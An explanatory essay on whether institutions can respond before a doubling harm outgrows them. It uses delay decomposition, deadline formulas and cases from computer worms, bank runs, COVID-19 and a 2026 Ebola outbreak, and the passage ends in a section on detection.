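# Doubling Time and Decision Time: Can Institutions Respond Before a Harm Spreads?

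## Doubling time, response time and the four delays

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer began spreading between machines running Microsoft's database software. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines. Many network operators were blocking its traffic within the hour, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the blocking did nothing to limit the spread.

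Many other harms grow by doubling. Infectious diseases do, because each patient can infect several more people, and bank runs can, when depositors hear that others are leaving. An institution such as a health ministry, a central bank or a company's security team is usually responsible for stopping such a harm. Somebody there has to notice the harm, work out what to do, get permission and then do it, and the harm keeps doubling in the meantime. Whether the response arrives in time therefore depends on how the institution's response time compares with the harm's doubling time.

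### Growth by doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth at each moment is proportional to its size at that moment. If N₀ is the size at the start and r is the growth rate, the size after time t is

N(t) = N₀ · e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the value of t that makes e^(rt) equal to 2, and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

Suppose ten people have an infection and the growth rate, r, is 0.1 a day. The doubling time, T, is then 6.9 days. After four weeks roughly 164 people have had the infection, and after eight weeks about 2,700.

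An analyst can calculate r from two counts by dividing the difference of their logarithms by the time between them. In the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, confirmed cases rose from 105 to 263 over five days in late May. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to obtain a growth rate of 0.184 a day and a doubling time of 3.8 days. Where the data are too poor for this, modellers assume a doubling time and convert it into a rate. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) uses doubling times of 7, 10 and 14 days (0.1, 0.07 and 0.05 a day) for the same outbreak. With one set of assumptions about deaths, the estimated size of the outbreak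 ranged from 371 to 596 cases, depending on the doubling time.

The growth rate r is easy to confuse with the percentage rise from one day to the next, which is slightly larger. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated r at about 0.22 a day for Britain in March 2020, a doubling time of just over three days. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, give a daily rise of 22.8 percent for the Ebola outbreak. Though close to the British figure, this corresponds to r = 0.205 and a doubling time of 3.4 days. For slow growth the difference hardly matters, and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time. World oil consumption, for example, grew by 7 percent a year until the 1970s, so it doubled every ten years (Meadows 1989, in a column on exponential growth).

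Meadows also retold an old French riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29. On day 25 the lily covers only about 3 percent of the water, so an owner who looked that day would see little reason to hurry.

### Why growth bends

No harm doubles forever. Slammer picked internet addresses at random, and as it spread, more and more of its attempts landed on machines that it had already infected. The standard model of this effect multiplies the growth rate by the share of the population still untouched. If i is the infected share, then

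di/dt = r · i · (1 − i)

When i is 1 percent, growth is almost exactly exponential. When i is 50 percent, the growth rate per infected machine has fallen by half, and at 90 percent it is a tenth of its initial value. Plotted over time, the infected share forms an S-shaped curve, called the logistic curve, that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

Slammer's growth slowed as it spread. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. If it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds from a single machine, it would have passed that figure after seventeen doublings, in less than two and a half minutes. It took longer, partly because it ran out of targets and partly because its own traffic congested the networks.

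Growth in reported Ebola cases also slowed in the Congolese outbreak, where the doubling time lengthened from 3.8 days in late May to 28.6 days in mid-July. Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted four curves to the counts, and the pure exponential fitted worst. The best fit was a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that slows early and then levels off gradually, in this case near 3,500 cases. The researchers warned that the projections were highly uncertain and that the counts could not show whether growth had slowed because of better control, slower testing or late reporting. *WHO: Ebola case count has more than doubled in 3 months*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported 11,536 confirmed cases by mid-November, more than any of the three July scenarios had projected for January 2027.

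An institution cannot count on the harm's growth slowing in time to help. The exponential formula is a fair description of the early phase, when the harm is small and easiest to stop.

### Four delays and their clocks

The detection delay runs from the start of the harm until someone recognizes it. The deliberation delay follows, while people work out what is happening and what to do, and ends when they have a definite measure to propose. The authorization delay runs from then until someone with the legal or organizational power to act gives the order. The execution delay runs from the order until the measure works in practice.

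The response time, L, starts at detection, so it is the sum of the deliberation, authorization and execution delays and excludes the detection delay. The longest L can be without the response coming too late depends on T and on how large a harm the countermeasure can still stop.

An invented outbreak shows how to divide a dated log. A lung infection starts with one stallholder in a town's covered market, and the number of cases doubles every three days.

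| Date | Event | Delay that ends here | People infected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First stallholder catches the infection | – | 1 |
| 13 March | A hospital doctor sees a cluster of odd pneumonias and reports it | Detection, 12 days | 16 |
| 17 March | After tests and interviews, health officers propose closing the market | Deliberation, 4 days | 40 |
| 20 March | The mayor signs the order after a legal review | Authorization, 3 days | 81 |
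| 22 March | Notices are up, guards are in place and the market is shut | Execution, 2 days | 128 |

The response time here is nine days, or three doublings, during which the outbreak grows to eight times its size. Because it grows by the same factor each day, saving a day in the mayor's office reduces infections as much as saving a day in the hospital. Either one leaves about 102 people infected when the market shuts, instead of 128.

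The last clock is the easiest to misread. Execution ends on 22 March, when infection in the market stops, but known cases will keep rising for days as people already infected fall ill and get tested. Pellis and colleagues put this lag at about nine days for COVID-19. After the British government advised people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept growing for nine days and rose roughly eightfold before the curve began to flatten. Governments that watched only case counts could not tell whether a measure had worked, and across Europe they added stronger ones while they waited.

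People can also disagree about where the earlier boundaries fall in real logs. In the Ebola outbreak, Akem and Oben date the first known patient's symptoms to 24 April 2026. On 5 May a community alert on social media described unexplained deaths, and on 8 May an official alert went to the province. The first laboratory tests were negative for the Zaire species of Ebola and several other diseases. On 14 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found a different ebolavirus, and the government declared an outbreak the next day.

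If detection ended with the laboratory result, it took 20 days and was followed by almost no deliberation. If it ended with the community alert, it took 11 days, and working out what the disease was took another nine. The second reading fits the definitions above better, since people had recognized on 5 May that something was killing their neighbors. The 11 days are a minimum, because the virus may have been spreading for weeks before the first known patient. The declaration took one day. Most of the lost time was spent noticing and identifying the disease, which a single figure of "three weeks to respond" would have hidden.

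### Where the division comes from

This way of dividing a delay has a well-known source in economics, Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). Friedman asked whether a government could steady the economy by deciding case by case when to tax, spend or change the money supply. He split the total lag into three parts, which economists now call the recognition lag (from when action is needed until someone sees the need), the action lag (from then until someone acts) and the effect lag (from the action until its effects).

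Friedman used the division to argue for automatic rules. Under his proposal, tax receipts would fall and unemployment payments would rise automatically in a slump, so the recognition lag would vanish and good administration could make the action lag negligible. The effect lag would remain, and he thought legal reform could do little about it. For decisions made case by case, he expected the action lag to depend on the tool. A central bank can buy securities almost at once. A tax change takes much longer. Settling every detail beforehand removes the time spent deciding, but officials must still inform taxpayers, circulate forms and give tax offices time to adjust. Friedman admitted that a good deal of this was "highly conjectural", and he had no trustworthy data on how long the effects took.

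The recognition lag is the same as the detection delay. Friedman's action lag combines deliberation, authorization and the preparatory part of execution. It helps to separate these because they have different remedies. Better evidence can shorten deliberation, for example, but it doesn't help a health officer who knows what to do and lacks the power to order it.

His main worry also applies only partly. An economy often recovers by itself, so a late stimulus can arrive during a boom and make matters worse. Penn State's course notes *Growth, Delays, and Tipping Points* compare this to a shower with slow pipes, in which the bather feels no change, keeps turning up the hot water and then gets scalded. With a doubling harm, a late measure is usually just too small for the harm by the time it arrives. But institutions can make the bather's mistake there too, as the stacking of COVID-19 measures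 suggests.

Researchers in later fields divided response time in ways that suited their own work. Akem and Oben, working in public health, measure the gaps between dated milestones such as first symptoms, first alert, laboratory result and declaration. In computer security, *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues on containing worms, defines reaction time as the time needed to detect the attack, pass the information to every participating machine and activate the block. The definition leaves out deliberation and authorization because the researchers were looking for a defense that works without people.

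### Why the delays are called fixed

The delays are fixed, meaning that their length does not depend on the doubling time of the harm. A committee that must give a week's notice of its meetings must do so whether cases double daily or yearly. New staff need the same training, and a legal notice runs for the same number of days. *Internet Quarantine* compares worms with older computer viruses, which needed a person to pass them on. Worms spread many orders of magnitude faster, but people still apply patches at roughly the old pace. Writing and testing a patch takes days. After the Code Red worm of July 2001, it took sixteen days for most of the affected machines to be patched, and thousands were still unpatched six weeks later.

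Treating the delays as fixed is a simplification. Some delays grow with the harm, because the harm uses up the staff and equipment that the response needs. On one day early in the Ebola outbreak, laboratory staff analyzed all 27 samples that arrived. On 27 May, the laboratory in Ituri, the worst-hit province, received 73 samples and analyzed three.

Other delays shrink in an emergency. Parliaments can sit overnight and waive their notice periods, and some officials are allowed to act first and consult afterwards. The head of the World Health Organization declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency on 17 May, two days after the Congolese government announced it, without waiting for the emergency committee's first meeting on 19 May. That meeting led to formal recommendations on 22 May. Such procedures remove the wait for a scheduled meeting, but it still takes time to read the evidence,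 draft an order and get people to the right place, so even a very fast sitting takes hours.

Whether hours are fast enough depends on the harm. The table gives doubling times where researchers have measured them. For bank runs, it instead gives the share of money withdrawn and how long that took, from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023).

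| Harm | When | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Moore and colleagues, 2003 |
| Code Red worm | July 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes | Moore and colleagues, 2003 |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 25% of deposits left in one day | St. Louis Fed, 2023 |
| Run on Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% of funding left in 10 days | St. Louis Fed, 2023 |
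| COVID-19 in Europe | Early 2020 | Doubled about every 3 days | Pellis and colleagues, 2020 |
| Ebola in DR Congo, reported cases | Late May 2026 | Doubled in 3.8 days | Mwenebitu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Same outbreak | Mid-July 2026 | Doubling time of 28.6 days | Mwenebitu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Same outbreak | August to November 2026 | More than doubled in three months | CIDRAP, 2026 |

The amount of spread during an hour's delay differs in almost every row. At the speed of COVID-19 in early 2020, the epidemic grew by about 1 percent in an hour. Code Red infections could triple in that time, and Slammer ran out of machines to infect long before an hour had passed.

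## How much delay a spreading harm allows

To work out how much time it has to respond, an institution needs three numbers: the doubling time, the size of the harm when somebody notices it, and the largest size the countermeasure can still stop.

### The deadline

Call the size at detection D. If the harm keeps doubling until the countermeasure takes effect, and stops growing at that moment, its size when stopped, S, is

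S = D × 2^(L/T)

The exponent, L/T, is the number of doublings that fit into the response time. In the invented market outbreak, S was 16 × 2^(9/3), or 128 people.

Whether 128 is too many depends on the containment capacity, C. Suppose the town's health workers can find and isolate at most 100 infected people once the market is shut. The response succeeds only if S is no larger than C. Setting S equal to C and solving for L gives the available time:

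L* = T × log₂(C/D)

The logarithm is the number of times the harm can double before it outgrows the countermeasure. Here C/D is 6.25, so the harm can double about 2.6 times, which takes just under eight days, and the town needed nine.

If a countermeasure can still stop a harm that has grown a thousandfold since detection, the institution has about ten doubling times to act, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. That is 30 days if the harm doubles every three days, 10 hours if it doubles every hour, and about 85 seconds if it doubles as fast as the Slammer worm did.

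| C/D | Doublings available | L* at T = 3 days | L* at T = 1 hour | L* at T = 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 days | 3.3 hours | 28 seconds |
| 100 | 6.6 | 20 days | 6.6 hours | 56 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 30 days | 10 hours | 85 seconds |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 40 days | 13.3 hours | 113 seconds |

Responding one doubling time sooner always halves the harm, because 2^((L−T)/T) is half of 2^(L/T), where L is the delay and T is the doubling time. In the market town, responding three days sooner leaves 64 people infected instead of 128. Responding to Slammer 8.5 seconds sooner would also have halved the harm.

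### Four levers

An institution can try to change any of the four quantities in these formulas. It can shorten its response (L), slow the harm to lengthen T, notice the harm while D is smaller, or prepare a countermeasure with a larger C. The table shows the effect of changing each quantity by a factor of two in the market outbreak.

| Change | Size when stopped | Available time | Nine-day deadline test |
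|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 7.9 days | Late by 1.1 days |
| Halve L to 4.5 days | 45 | 7.9 days | 3.4 days to spare |
| Double T to 6 days | 45 | 15.9 days | 6.9 days to spare |
| Halve D to 8 people | 64 | 10.9 days | 1.9 days to spare |
| Double C to 200 people | 128 | 10.9 days | 1.9 days to spare |

L and T have the larger effect here because they are in the exponent. Halving L reduces the growth during the response to its square root, in this case from a factor of 8 to about 2.8. Over a response of ten doublings, it would reduce the growth from a factor of 1,024 to 32. Halving D halves the final size however long the response takes, so halving L does more than halving D whenever the response lasts more than two doubling times.

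The available time is also proportional to T, but it depends on D and C only logarithmically. Doubling T doubles the available time, while doubling C or halving D adds one doubling time. A tenfold increase in C, such as ten times as many isolation beds, adds 3.3 doubling times. That is ten days for COVID-19 in early 2020, but only 28 seconds for Slammer.

Slowing the harm can allow a much longer delay. Williamson, a researcher at HP Laboratories, proposed a "throttle" that limits how often a computer may contact machines that are new to it. According to Moore and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine*, installing throttles on every computer could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. Growth would still be exponential, but with a tenfold slowdown, a worm as fast as Slammer would take 14 minutes to grow a thousandfold instead of 85 seconds.

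Overestimating the doubling time T overstates the time available to respond by the same proportion. Most early studies of COVID-19 gave doubling times of five to seven days, while Pellis and colleagues found about three in Europe. A thousandfold margin allows about ten doublings, so a planner who assumed a doubling time of six days would have expected 60 days to respond but had about 30.

The better-known reproduction number, R, cannot replace T here because it contains no information about time. R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R₀ is its value when nobody is immune and there are no controls. Pellis and colleagues point out that an R₀ of 2.2 fits an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days, but also one that doubles every 3.5 days if people pass the infection on sooner. With a thousandfold margin, the available time would be 74 days in the slower epidemic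 and 35 in the faster one.

C depends on the kind of countermeasure. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) explains that health workers can contain an outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts while there are few cases, but perhaps not once cases exceed the capacity for testing or tracing. The effectiveness of masks and limits on gatherings depends much less on the size of the outbreak, but these measures burden everyone. An institution can therefore raise C by switching to a broader measure, but this places a greater burden on society.

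A single number also makes the limit look sharper than it is. In the model in *Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics* (Gardner and Kilpatrick, 2021), tracing gradually lost its effect as the workload grew. Once there were ten times as many contacts as the tracers could handle, the tracers reached fewer than a tenth of them. Tracing then did little to slow the epidemic, no matter how soon after the first symptoms it began.

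### Blocking machines one by one or all at once

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues tested two countermeasures against a simulated worm modeled on Code Red. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible internet addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second.

One countermeasure was a blacklist. Once the system had detected an infected machine, all the others ignored its traffic. The other was a content filter, which blocked any traffic containing the worm's code, whoever sent it. For both, the reaction time included the detection delay.

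The researchers ran every case at least 100 times and measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, which they thought was about the least time skilled specialists would need to write and distribute a repair. They used the 95th percentile, a bad outbreak that only one in twenty exceeds, rather than the average. They counted a defense as completely effective if it kept even this outbreak to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines.

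In the ideal case, where every machine took part, the blacklist was completely effective only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes, while the filter still worked completely with a reaction time of up to two hours.

The 20 minutes follow from the worm's speed. Of the 2³² addresses, 360,000 belong to vulnerable machines, so at ten attempts a second an infected machine needs on average

2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds

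to find its first victim, or 19.9 minutes. If the other machines block it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they block it later, the outbreak grows, even though every infected machine eventually ends up on the blacklist. With reaction times between 20 and 30 minutes, the infected share rose steeply. With two hours or more, the worm infected all the vulnerable machines within the day.

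Defenders have to update the blacklist in time for every infected machine, but they have to update the filter in time only once, because the first infection reveals what to block everywhere. The formula for L* describes the filter's case.

The simulated worm grows at a rate of 1/1,193 per second, so it doubles every 13.8 minutes. An average outbreak takes 11.8 doublings to grow from one machine to 3,600, or 1 percent, which sets a deadline of 2 hours 43 minutes. But when this kind of growth starts from a single machine, one outbreak in twenty reaches at least three times the average size. Allowing for that removes 1.6 doublings and shortens the deadline to about 2 hours 20 minutes, close to the simulated result. The real Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so the deadlines for both countermeasures would have been nearly three times as long.

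Faster worms leave less time. At 100 attempts a second, the blacklist had to react within three minutes to keep infections to 10 percent, and the filter within 18 minutes. (Elsewhere in the paper, Moore and colleagues give 18 minutes for a 1 percent limit, but the formula, with the same allowance for bad luck, gives 19 minutes for 10 percent and 14 for 1 percent.) At 1,000 attempts a second, even the filter had to react within two minutes. Such a worm would double every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly as fast as Slammer did.

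All these deadlines assume that every machine takes part. Moore and colleagues replaced this assumption with a map of the real internet and put filters in the 100 best-connected networks. Most of these were large internet providers, and together they covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. Even when the filters reacted in less than a second, a worm making 100 attempts a second infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines within a day, because it kept spreading through the 0.3 percent of paths that remained open. L was close to zero, but the filters only lengthened T and did not stop the growth.

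Which networks had filters mattered more than how many did. Filters at the edges of half of all networks, more than 5,000, could not keep infection to 10 percent, even for a worm that made ten infection attempts a second, as Code Red did. With a two-hour reaction time, filters in just the 40 largest providers kept infection by the same worm below 5 percent.

### Isolating people before they infect others

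Isolating patients works like a blacklist, and it has a similar threshold. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, derived it from two quantities. One is R₀. The other, θ, is the share of infections that people pass on before they have symptoms or without ever having any. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptoms, each infected person still infects R₀ × θ others. The outbreak shrinks if this product is less than one:

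θ < 1/R₀

The researchers estimated both quantities for four infections.

| Infection | R₀ | θ | 1/R₀ | Would isolation alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | 25% to 50% | Yes |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | 10% to 25% | Not reliably, but with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30% to 50% | 5% at the highest R₀ | No, and tracing would hardly help |
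| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | 20% at the highest R₀ | No, and tracing would hardly help |

Fraser and colleagues assumed isolation without delay. To allow for a delay, an analyst counts toward θ every infection that a patient passes on before isolation, with or without symptoms, so a delay can only raise θ. In Hong Kong, SARS patients were often ill for two days or more before entering hospital, but the amount of virus in their bodies did not peak until five to ten days after they fell ill. Doctors therefore still had time to isolate many of them before they were most infectious.

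COVID-19 patients were infectious earlier. *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset* gives a best estimate that people who developed symptoms passed on 65 percent of their infections before those symptoms began. Its three other models gave 49 to 56 percent. For isolation alone to work, the share would have to be below 50 percent with an R₀ of 2, or below 33 percent with an R₀ of 3. Health workers therefore had to reach patients' contacts before those contacts fell ill.

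*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes tracing as a middle way between measures aimed only at known cases, which use few resources but are often too weak, and measures for the whole population, which usually work but use many resources. Tracing helped control smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in Britain.

Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, connected the threshold for case-by-case measures to the growth rate, r. If health workers find and isolate infected people at a constant rate, the epidemic shrinks once that rate exceeds r. The average wait from infection to isolation must therefore be shorter than 1/r, or 1.44 doubling times. This limit is again 20 minutes for the simulated worm, and 2.2 years for HIV in South Africa in the 1990s, which grew at about 0.45 a year. For COVID-19 with a doubling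 time of three days, it is 4.3 days, slightly less than the average time from infection to first symptoms in most of the estimates Pellis and colleagues collected.

Delay can determine whether case-by-case measures work at all, but a general measure must divide transmission by more than R to work. Dushoff and Park give the example of condom use that prevents 75 percent of HIV transmission. This divides R by four, so it can stop the epidemic if R was below four. Starting a year late makes the epidemic larger but does not change whether the measure works.

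The same test explains the 0.3 percent of open paths. People recover or die, which limits how many others they can infect, but an infected machine keeps attacking until someone repairs it. There is therefore no fixed R that a partial filter could bring below 1.

Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, simulated delays in testing and tracing. In their model, people had already reduced their contacts enough to bring R, the average number of people each infected person infects, down to 1.2, and about 40 percent of infections took place before symptoms. If patients were tested as soon as they had symptoms and tracers reached their contacts at once, R fell to 0.8, even with only 80 percent of patients tested and 80 percent of contacts traced. If three days or more passed between symptoms and diagnosis, even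 perfect tracing did not bring R below one. Health workers could prevent 79.9 percent of further infections per diagnosed patient with no delay, 41.8 percent after three days and 4.9 percent after seven.

Kretzschmar and colleagues also found that a tracing app used by only a fifth of the population would reduce R by 17.6 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for conventional tracing. However, they assumed that the app would also remove a four-day wait for a test, so part of the app's advantage came from faster testing.

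In the model from *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, contact tracing that took more than five days on average had almost no effect, however many contacts the tracers found. The total time from a patient's test until the tracers reached the contacts mattered most, and it made little difference whether the laboratory or the tracers caused the delay.

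*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* reviewed 18 modelling studies, which consistently found that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the disease and that delayed tracing could only slow it. The evidence from real epidemics is much weaker. The review also included 14 observational studies that linked tracing with better control, but rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

In September and October 2020, a computer fault in England delayed the transfer of 15,861 positive Covid-19 results to the national tracing system. The patients got their results as usual, but tracing took six days after the test instead of three. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, compared these cases with 43,742 others from the same days. They looked especially at the contacts of people whom the first patients had infected, the group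 that late warnings were most likely to harm. Among those contacts who lived in other households, 7.9 percent caught the virus, against 5.9 percent in the comparison group. Overall infection rates, hospital admissions and deaths showed no clear difference. Fetzer and Graeber had earlier estimated from regional data that the fault led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths.

Findlater and colleagues counted only contacts whom patients reported, so they may have missed some of the damage. But there are good reasons to expect the extra delay to have had a small effect. Most reported contacts lived with the patient, and isolation helps less within a household. Many people were already seeing few others, and some patients probably warned their contacts themselves. Tracing was also slow for the comparison group. Much of the transmission may already have happened in the first three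 days, in which case another three days would have done little further harm. Because neither group was traced quickly, the English result is weak evidence against fast tracing.

### Why reversal takes longer than the delay

A late response must also last longer. Fraser and colleagues approximate the doubling time as ln 2 × Tg / (R₀ − 1), where Tg is the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. This corresponds to a growth rate of (R − 1)/Tg. Once a measure brings R below one, cases shrink at a rate of (1 − R)/Tg.

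Suppose a measure lowers R from 2.5 to 0.8. Cases that were growing at a rate of 1.5/Tg then shrink at 0.2/Tg, so each day of growth takes seven and a half days to undo. Even a measure that stopped all transmission would take a day and a half to undo each day of growth. Cases can shrink only so fast because R cannot fall below zero, but their growth has no such limit.

*Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in real outbreaks. On average, the cities took their first distancing measure 13 days after the first reported case and contained the outbreak about eight days later. Among the 36 cities that used all seven types of measure in the study, each day of delay in starting prolonged the outbreak by 2.41 days (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 3.86).

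The estimate is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers counted an outbreak as contained once they were confident that R was below one, which happens before cases return to their former level. Their model explained only 27 percent of the variation between cities, and they had no data on how much testing each city did.

The gap between the time a harm takes to spread and the time it takes to respond can be much larger with computer worms. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, but patching most of them took sixteen days.

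Faster information can reduce both the harm and the restrictions needed to control it. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that keeps adjusting its restrictions to the latest case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of fourteen, total cases were 80 percent lower and the average level of restrictions was 6.7 percent lower.

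### Where the formula misleads

The formula for S ignores saturation, so it overestimates the size of a harm that is running out of targets. The effect on the deadline is fairly small. The simulated Code Red reaches 10 percent of its targets about two minutes later on the logistic curve than on the exponential curve, and half of its targets 14 minutes later, or one doubling time.

Using a single doubling time also means assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the SARS epidemic, a large proportion of all cases came from a few events in which one person infected many others. Fraser and colleagues concluded that early isolation of the people who caused these events would have changed the epidemic dramatically. A one-day delay can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on whom the infection reaches that day.

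Uneven connections probably also made the partial filter less effective than its coverage suggests. The 100 filtering networks covered 98.9 percent of the paths between individual vulnerable machines. If the open paths had been spread evenly, a worm making 100 attempts a second would have doubled about every two hours and infected roughly 2,000 machines in a day, less than 1 percent of those vulnerable. In the simulation it infected at least 18 percent. Allowing for a bad outbreak explains a factor of about three in that gap. Much of the rest presumably comes from clusters of machines inside the same network, which could still infect one another.

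People often change their behavior before anyone orders them to. Thompson and colleagues note that diseases with a reputation for severity, such as Ebola, give people a stronger reason to avoid infection. T then lengthens during the response time, and the formula overstates the harm caused by the delay. Anyone estimating the harm from England's late lockdown in March 2020 has to decide how much voluntary change to assume. Behavior can also shorten T, as when depositors who expect a bank to close hurry to withdraw their money first.

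Chance affects an outbreak most during its first few cases. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* reports simulations of bird flu spreading between people. More than three quarters of the simulated outbreaks ended with fewer than ten cases, without any intervention. With an R₀ of 1.1, the average outbreak had 41 cases and the largest had 5,705. An institution that responded to one of the small outbreaks could easily credit its speed for ending an outbreak that would have ended by chance anyway.

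An outbreak can also, by chance, double faster than average. In simulations without any defense, Code Red infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines in four hours on average, but 80 percent in a bad outbreak. Moore and colleagues advised against designing a defense for the average case, because it would fail regularly.

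## Detection: how large the harm is when someone notices

The formula for the available time treats D, the size of the harm at detection, as given, but in practice D depends on how people look for the harm. Most detection methods respond to size. A ward full of pneumonia patients attracts attention that a single patient would not. Under Liberia's rules, described in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026), one suspected case of mpox is enough for an alert, while bloody diarrhoea needs five.

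If a harm starts with N₀ cases and someone notices it once there are D, the time until detection is

t = T × log₂(D/N₀)

An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every six days reaches 100 cases after about 40 days. One that doubles every three days reaches 100 after about 20. If health workers notice each outbreak at 100 cases, they detect the faster one sooner, which can look like good surveillance. But if they can contain at most 1,000 cases, they have about 20 days left to stop the slow outbreak and only 10 to stop the fast one. In both, two thirds of the available time has passed before anyone notices the outbreak, because growing from 1 case to 100 takes twice as many doublings as growing from 100 to 1,000.

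### The lag before a signal

Signals also arrive late. An infected person feels nothing during the incubation period and may then wait before seeing a doctor, and a laboratory needs time to run tests. In a computer system, the lag may be the time until an administrator next reads the logs. These lags are fixed too, and during a lag the harm grows unseen by a factor of 2^(lag/T), where T is the doubling time. If someone reads a log once a day, a harm that doubles every hour can grow almost 17-millionfold between two readings.

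For COVID-19, Pellis and colleagues put the time from infection to symptoms at about five days. The time from symptoms to hospital averaged another 5.1 days in Britain but only 2.6 in Singapore. If infections double every three days, then between a patient's infection and arrival at hospital, before any testing, they grow tenfold in Britain and less than sixfold in Singapore.

Let d be the size of the harm at the moment when the signal starts on its way. The size at detection is then d × 2^(lag/T), and the available time becomes

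L* = T × log₂(C/d) − lag

The lag shortens the available time by the same number of days whatever the doubling time, so it matters most when few days are available. The table applies a nine-day lag to the two outbreaks above.

| | Doubling every 6 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak reaches 100 cases | Day 40 | Day 20 |
| Signal arrives | Day 49 | Day 29 |
| Cases by then | 283 | 800 |
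| Outbreak passes 1,000 cases | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Time left to respond | 11 days | 1 day |

With a lag of ten days or more, even an instant response to the fast outbreak would come too late, and better management afterwards cannot make up the lost time. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* treats measurement delay as a fundamental limit on control that a government cannot remove by changing how strongly it reacts to the counts.

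### Cases that the detector misses

Doctors and laboratories see only some of the cases, so a small count can hide a large outbreak. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, simulated outbreaks in which each infected person had some chance, p, of entering a detection system. The system raised the alarm after it had caught k people and a further lag had passed. On average, the number of infections at detection was close to

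D ≈ k × R₀^g / p

where g is the number of generations of infection that fit into the lag. R₀^g is the same unseen growth as 2^(lag/T), counted in generations instead of days.

Suppose 3 percent of infected people need hospital care, the rate Liu and colleagues use for COVID-19, and doctors become suspicious after three such patients. Three patients correspond to about 100 infections. With an R₀ of 2.5 and a lag of two generations, the number of infections reaches about 625 before doctors raise the alarm. Testing twice the share of infected people would halve that number, and shortening the lag by one generation would divide it by 2.5.

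The researchers then asked whether systematic testing would have found COVID-19 earlier in Wuhan. They estimated that about 3,400 infections had occurred by the time doctors reported the outbreak in late December 2019. Routinely testing hospital patients for whole families of viruses would have found it after about 2,300 infections, about three days earlier. Sewage testing would not have found it until about 4,600 infections, because each treatment plant served about 650,000 people, which diluted the virus. It would have found the outbreak before doctors did only in areas with fewer than 480,000 people.

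Three days is a small gain, but the same improvement can gain much more time against a slow disease. For other diseases, Liu and colleagues assumed that ordinary medical care catches two thirds as many cases as systematic hospital testing would. Hospital testing would therefore detect any outbreak when it was about a third smaller, a little over half a doubling time earlier. For HIV, the gain came to 110 weeks. The size of the gain depends on the two-thirds ratio, which the researchers had fitted to Wuhan alone.

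### From a signal to someone who can act

A signal can exist for days before anyone recognizes it, and the person who recognizes it may have no power to act. In the invented market town, the signal existed as soon as several people with the same unusual pneumonia were in the hospital, but nobody recognized it until a doctor connected the cases. If the doctor had told only colleagues on the ward, the health officers would still not have known.

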